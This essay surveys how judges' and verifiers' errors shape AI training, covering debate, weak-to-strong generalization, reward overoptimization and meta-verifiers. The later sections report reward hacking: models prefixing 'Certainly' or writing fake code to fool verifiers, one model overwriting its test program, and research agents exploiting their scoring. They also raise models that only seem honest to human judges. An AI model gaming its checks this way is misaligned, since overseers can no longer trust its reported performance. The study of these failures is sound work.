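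The prover-estimator theorem supports a more ambitious test. In theory, we can use the score Alice earns against a well-trained Bob to measure how often her answers are correct, but the scores may be tiny. With a stability of 4 and five levels of smaller claims, the guaranteed average score for an honest Alice is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002. To detect that 10% of her answers were wrong, we would have to notice a difference of about 0.00002, and the human judge's errors could easily be larger.

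Developers can also test a judge by recording its verdicts on open questions and waiting for some of the answers, perhaps from an experiment or a proof that a kernel accepts. Nobody knew these answers at the time of the debate, so neither the debaters nor the judge could have learned them from earlier material. However, the questions answered first will tend to be easier, so even if the judge did well on them, we would be less certain of its verdicts on the questions that remain open.

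## What training does with a judge's errors

Debate and similar arrangements can reduce a judge's mistakes, but some will remain. A model trained on the judge's verdicts may be more accurate than the judge or much less accurate, depending mainly on whether the remaining mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose volunteers label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and each label has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent of one another, a learner can do much better than any volunteer by recognizing which photographs show the same species and giving them all the most common label. That label is right 92% of the time with 11 photographs of a species, 98% with 25, and more than 99.99% with 101.

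Now suppose the volunteers all use the same guidebook, which is correct for 70% of species. A label still has a 70% chance of being right, but for any species the guidebook gets wrong, all 101 labels are wrong. This error is systematic, so the learner will be correct for 70% of species however many labels or photographs it gets.

Most sets of labels contain both kinds of error. If the guidebook is wrong about 20% of species and the volunteers also make occasional slips, more photographs will bring the learner's accuracy close to 80% but no further. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the labels how accurate a model trained on them can become.

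### Students that outperform their teachers

When a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI because they wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people:

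1. Train a weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a strong model on those labels, including the mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

In one test, an old image classifier called AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones. Learning from AlexNet's labels therefore gave the stronger model 7.6 of the 18.3 points by which it beat AlexNet when trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

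The main experiments used language models that are now several generations old. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. This last result is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

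Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but it hardly improved on the teacher when the task let it reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. In an extreme version, they added the weak model's opinion to the end of every question and asked the student what it thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, presumably because the student could now match its labels by repeating the opinion.

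In the ordinary experiments, the largest students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which would make human mistakes easy for them to predict and therefore to copy.

### Why a student does not copy every mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's improvement on its teacher to which examples the student treats as similar. Suppose ten film reviews say much the same thing in different words, and the teacher labels seven correctly and three incorrectly. A student that recognizes the similarity will give all ten the same label. The correct label matches the teacher's on seven reviews and the incorrect one on only three, so the student learns the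 correct label and corrects the three mistakes. A student that treats each review separately can match all ten of the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

The theory assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class. If the teacher had mislabelled seven of the ten reviews, the same student would have adopted the wrong label for all ten, including the three the teacher labelled correctly.

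Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the improvement. Imagine four identical boxes that each weigh 10 kg. A teacher estimates their weights as 8, 14, 9 and 13 kg. The student can see that they are identical, so it gives them all the same estimate, and the estimate that best fits the teacher's labels is their average, 11 kg. We can now calculate three mean squared errors:

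- The teacher's error is (2² + 4² + 1² + 3²) / 4 = 7.5.
- The student's error is 1² = 1.
- The difference between the student's estimates and the teacher's, called the *misfit*, is (3² + 3² + 2² + 2²) / 4 = 6.5.

The student improves on the teacher by 6.5, which is exactly the misfit. It drops the scattered part of the teacher's error but keeps the systematic part, an average overestimate of 1 kg. If the teacher's estimate had been 11 kg every time, the misfit would be zero and the student would have gained nothing.

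Charikar and colleagues prove that the gain is at least as large as the misfit when error is measured as squared error, the student can learn any mixture of two functions it can learn, and the student can learn the true function. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the idea to classification.

Anyone can calculate the misfit without knowing the right answers, but the misfit alone can't establish that a student has improved. Suppose the boxes look identical but weigh 8, 14, 9 and 13 kg. The teacher's labels, the student's estimates and the misfit are the same as before, but now the teacher is perfect and the student's error is 6.5. The theorem does not apply because the student cannot learn the true function, and no one can tell this from the labels.

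Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this is a general limit for a wide class of simple learners. In one of their examples, the same labels and the same student are compatible with either an improvement of 3 or a deterioration of 1, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not show which had happened, though correct labels can. When the task is to choose how to combine several weak teachers, the number of correct labels needed depends mostly on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how complicated the students are. The proof does not cover ordinary training of a whole language model, because it requires the student's answers to depend linearly on its labels, but it is hard to see why more complicated training would supply the missing information.

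Theories of this kind usually give the student some advantage, such as more capacity than the teacher or training that stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with neither. This student is trained on only a limited number of the teacher's labels, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes earlier analyses for ignoring how training makes the teacher and student depend on each other. This matters in practice because models that learned from similar data may already share the errors the student is supposed to correct.

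### Recent tests

Newer experiments give mixed results. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses a weak teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained only on labels with high predicted accuracy matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on correct labels. A trained student could then teach the next one, with further gains. However, somebody presumably had to know which labels were correct to train the network that selects them.

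*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to predict text partly by imitating teacher models. Weaker teachers helped students predict unfamiliar kinds of text. But the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, became worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, regardless of which smaller teacher it imitated.

Anthropic gave the problem to its own AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Agents running on Claude then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and could submit their attempts to a server for scoring. According to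 the article's headline, the results vanished in production.

The 97% score itself came from a judge, and the agents had spent 800 hours trying to raise it. Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the company had not anticipated. So it is unclear how much of the score reflects a better method of learning from weak teachers, and how much reflects a good fit to one pair of models and one test.

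### Justified beliefs from an unjustified source

If a student becomes more accurate than its teacher, can someone be justified in believing the student's answers when nobody would be justified in believing the teacher's? Philosophers have discussed a similar question about testimony, and many have assumed that a speaker can pass on only the knowledge or justification she already has.

Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who believes in creationism on religious grounds. The teacher accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, but it seems that her pupils can come to know it from her. Lackey concludes that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, whatever the speaker believes.

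This shows that a source need not be justified, but it doesn't cover weak teachers. The creationist's pupils only have to accept her statements, which are true, whereas a student trained on a weak model's labels has to end up disagreeing with the many that are false.

Sanford Goldberg's example is closer. A visitor sees a milk carton in a fridge and tells a child that there is milk. Someone in the house usually empties the carton at night and puts it back, but forgot to last night, so the visitor is right only by luck. But that person is standing next to the child and would have spoken up if the carton had been empty, so the child's belief is much more secure than the visitor's. What a strong model learned before it saw any weak labels may similarly make it unlikely to adopt certain mistakes. It has no such protection against mistakes that are systematic and easy to copy.

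Goldman's recursive clause, which requires justified inputs and a conditionally reliable inference, does not fit training well. An inference is conditionally reliable if it tends to produce true outputs from true inputs. But weak-to-strong generalization depends on what happens when many inputs are false. If the inputs are labels with 70% accuracy, for example, about 30% of them are false. A student that copied every label would have perfect conditional reliability but would be no more accurate than its teacher.

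The clause works better if we apply it after training. Someone reads the student model's answer and infers that it is correct. Her input is the belief that the model gave this answer, and her eyesight justifies that belief. Her inference is conditionally reliable if the model is usually right about such questions. The labels matter only because they affected the model's accuracy. This seems right to me, since our eyes can justify beliefs even though evolution, which produced them, did not start from justified beliefs.

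A reliabilist can allow justified beliefs to come from an unjustified teacher. An internalist will ask what reason the user has to think that the student improved on its teacher. Scoring the student against the teacher's labels can't give her one, because a student that copied every mistake will score higher than a perfect one. Burns and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when deciding when to stop training. On language tasks, choosing the stopping point with correct labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than choosing it with the weak teacher's labels.

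### How optimization undermines a judge

So far the teacher's labels have stayed fixed. When a judge scores a model's own outputs during training, the model can also produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Take again the judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of ordinary errors. At first, 50% of the model's outputs are correct and 49% contain ordinary errors. The other 1% are *exploits*, wrong outputs with some feature that makes the judge accept them every time. In each round of training, suppose that each kind of output becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The share of correct outputs after n rounds is then

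0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.49 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01)

| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | Outputs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 88.4% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 85.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 91.4% |
| 30 | 67.9% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 93.2% |
| 40 | 42.5% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 95.8% |

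Training works well for three rounds because it removes almost all the ordinary errors. After that, exploits start to replace correct outputs, because the judge rejects one correct output in ten but no exploits. By the fortieth round, the model is less accurate than it was at the start. A developer who looked only at the last column would see steady progress.

The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from about 89% on the original outputs to about 38% on those in the last row.

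Making exploits rarer helps less than getting the judge to reject fewer correct outputs. If exploits started as one in 10,000 outputs instead of one in 100, they would become the majority after about 81 rounds instead of 38. If they still started as one in 100 but the judge accepted 99% of correct outputs, it would take about 390 rounds. And if the judge accepted only 80% of exploits, they would never become the majority, because it would accept correct outputs more often.

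Real training is messier. It can discover exploits that were not among the original outputs, and developers often limit how far a model may move from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the effect with language models. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" models to predict its scores, then optimized outputs against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated many outputs and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the curve

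d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen outputs are from what the original model would typically produce, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly enough with the proxy's size for Gao and colleagues to predict where the peak would be. That prediction still requires the gold model, which developers who train on human preferences don't have.

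*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with newer models and noisy preferences. It increases the number of comparisons used to train the proxies from 600 to 300,000, and a formula based on the square root of the logarithm of that number fits the results well. That square root grows by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase, so improving a judge by collecting more labels takes a great many of them.

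### Noisy, spurious and exploited rewards

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of mistaken rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. To describe random errors, they use a quantity called Youden's index:

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of correct outputs rejected)

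J is the difference between a correct output's average reward and a wrong one's. For the 90/10 judge, J is 0.8, so the training signal is about 80% as strong as a perfect judge's and learning is slower. If J is zero, right and wrong outputs earn the same reward on average, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. In the reweighting example, J starts at 0.78 and is slightly negative by the end of the third round, when nearly all the remaining wrong outputs are exploits and accuracy starts to fall.

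Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were. But in a similar experiment, a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. Much of the tolerance may depend on errors being truly random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new random errors each time a model met the same programming problem, and warns that its controlled experiments do not cover a verifier's persistent blind spots.

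Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such blind spots directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program knew the right answers, so they could add a particular fault to an otherwise perfect verifier and watch what happened:

- **Random errors** at moderate levels slowed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy.
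- **Rejecting correct answers in a certain format** also mostly slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format.
- **Accepting answers that were nearly right** made progress stop early. After about 50 steps the verifier accepted almost everything, so the models had nothing more to learn from it.
- **Accepting any output that contained the word "Certainly"** left accuracy stuck at a middling level. The models put the word at the beginning and otherwise did the sum properly.
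- **Accepting any output that contained the word "python"** destroyed the ability to do sums. The models wrote fake computer code and followed it with a made-up result.

Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final accuracy was 85.6% when the verifier made no mistakes, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault, and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The two faulty rules are almost the same, and the difference in accuracy came from what the models did along with using the word. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, much as exploits fail to spread in the example if the judge often rejects them.

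The verifier's initial error rate predicted these results poorly. In one case, training collapsed even though the verifier at first accepted very few wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the verifier then made more mistakes. The task was very simple and the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often.

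Similar things happen with faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs contained only the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted.

Rewards can also be spurious, meaning they have little to do with correctness. Egashira and colleagues describe a study in which replacing the correct answers with random ones destroyed the benefit of training, but replacing them with wrong answers written by a language model only reduced it. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 9 points on one mathematics test, even when every label was supposed to be wrong. About 16% of those labels were actually right, and the others may have helped by rewarding answers that looked like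 serious attempts. If so, a rise in a model's accuracy is weak evidence that its judge was good, because some of the rise may come from abilities the model already had.

Some loopholes do much more harm than others. In a study of programming tests that were too lax, training raised the measured reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by 0.2. The reward was misleading, but the model was no worse. At the other extreme, a model that could overwrite the program that tested it did so 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

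### A verifier for the verifier

One response is to train a second verifier to check the first. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a kernel like Lean's cannot check.

Their first verifier receives a problem and a proof. It lists any faults it finds and gives the proof a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored some of the proofs, and if their score was s, the verifier's reward was

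1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier rewarded for the right score, whatever its reasons, could give a bad proof the low score it deserved while listing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the analysis and judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They then retrained the verifier with a reward that multiplied the accuracy of its score by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis with invented faults earned little.

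The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a better fit to the meta-verifier's mistakes. The result would be more convincing if mathematicians had graded the new analyses without seeing the meta-verifier's verdicts.

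At first, this chain of verifiers ended with the mathematicians' scores. In the last two rounds of training, however, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses the analysis several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
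4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets full marks.
5. The procedure discards any other proof or sends it to a mathematician.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so it is reasonable to expect the meta-verifier to catch false complaints. It helps much less with unreported faults. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 20% chance of noticing a certain mistake, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier has never learned to recognize that kind of mistake, all 64 will miss it, and the proof will get full marks. The next verifier then learns from this label that such proofs are correct, and the proof-writing model is rewarded for producing more of them.

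Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Better evidence comes from mathematicians who marked the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. So the training worked for competition problems, and the evidence for this comes from people who could still check the proofs.

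### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers can train AI research assistants on problems with known answers. But much of the hope for these assistants depends on also trusting them with questions where people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, such as how to make a more powerful AI system safe. Researchers have argued online about whether such trust could be justified.

The sceptics give the example of an essay contest whose judges always choose the most reassuring entry. A model trained on their verdicts will learn to write reassuring essays, and no amount of this training will teach it what the judges got wrong. The judges' error is systematic, like the guidebook's. Training on problems with checkable answers would avoid the biased judges, but the sceptics ask why a model that does well on those problems should be trustworthy on others.

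The optimists would train a model to imitate how people improve their opinions rather than repeat their current ones, which they agree would be a mistake. It would gain most of its abilities from checkable tasks, then get some training on harder ones with human oversight. Developers would then watch how it responds to new evidence. If it revises its opinions as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and is not deceiving the developers about its aims, they could let it work for much longer than any person could. The optimists expect the results to be about as good as if people had done all that work themselves.

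The sceptics reply that many short stretches of good reasoning do not add up to one long stretch. Some problems have to be solved step by step, by someone who remembers the earlier steps. A system with safe parts also may not be safe as a whole. They also say that attempts to divide difficult work among people who each see only a small part of it have gone badly.

Burns and colleagues have some evidence about the first step, from easy problems to hard ones. They trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, so bad labels were not an issue. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. In language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the rest. The models are old and the steps in difficulty were small, but the results suggest that success on checkable tasks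 carries over by different amounts in different subjects, and that we have to measure how much in each.

I think the optimists are right that people can be justified in trusting a model's solution to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. On a reliabilist view, it is enough that the model is in fact reliable on problems of that kind. But the optimists also assume that the model is not deceiving anyone and that people can recognize sensible reasoning. Both are claims about what human judges can detect. If developers use people's judgments of honesty and good sense to choose which models to keep or train further, they will favour models that seem honest and sensible, including any that only seem so.
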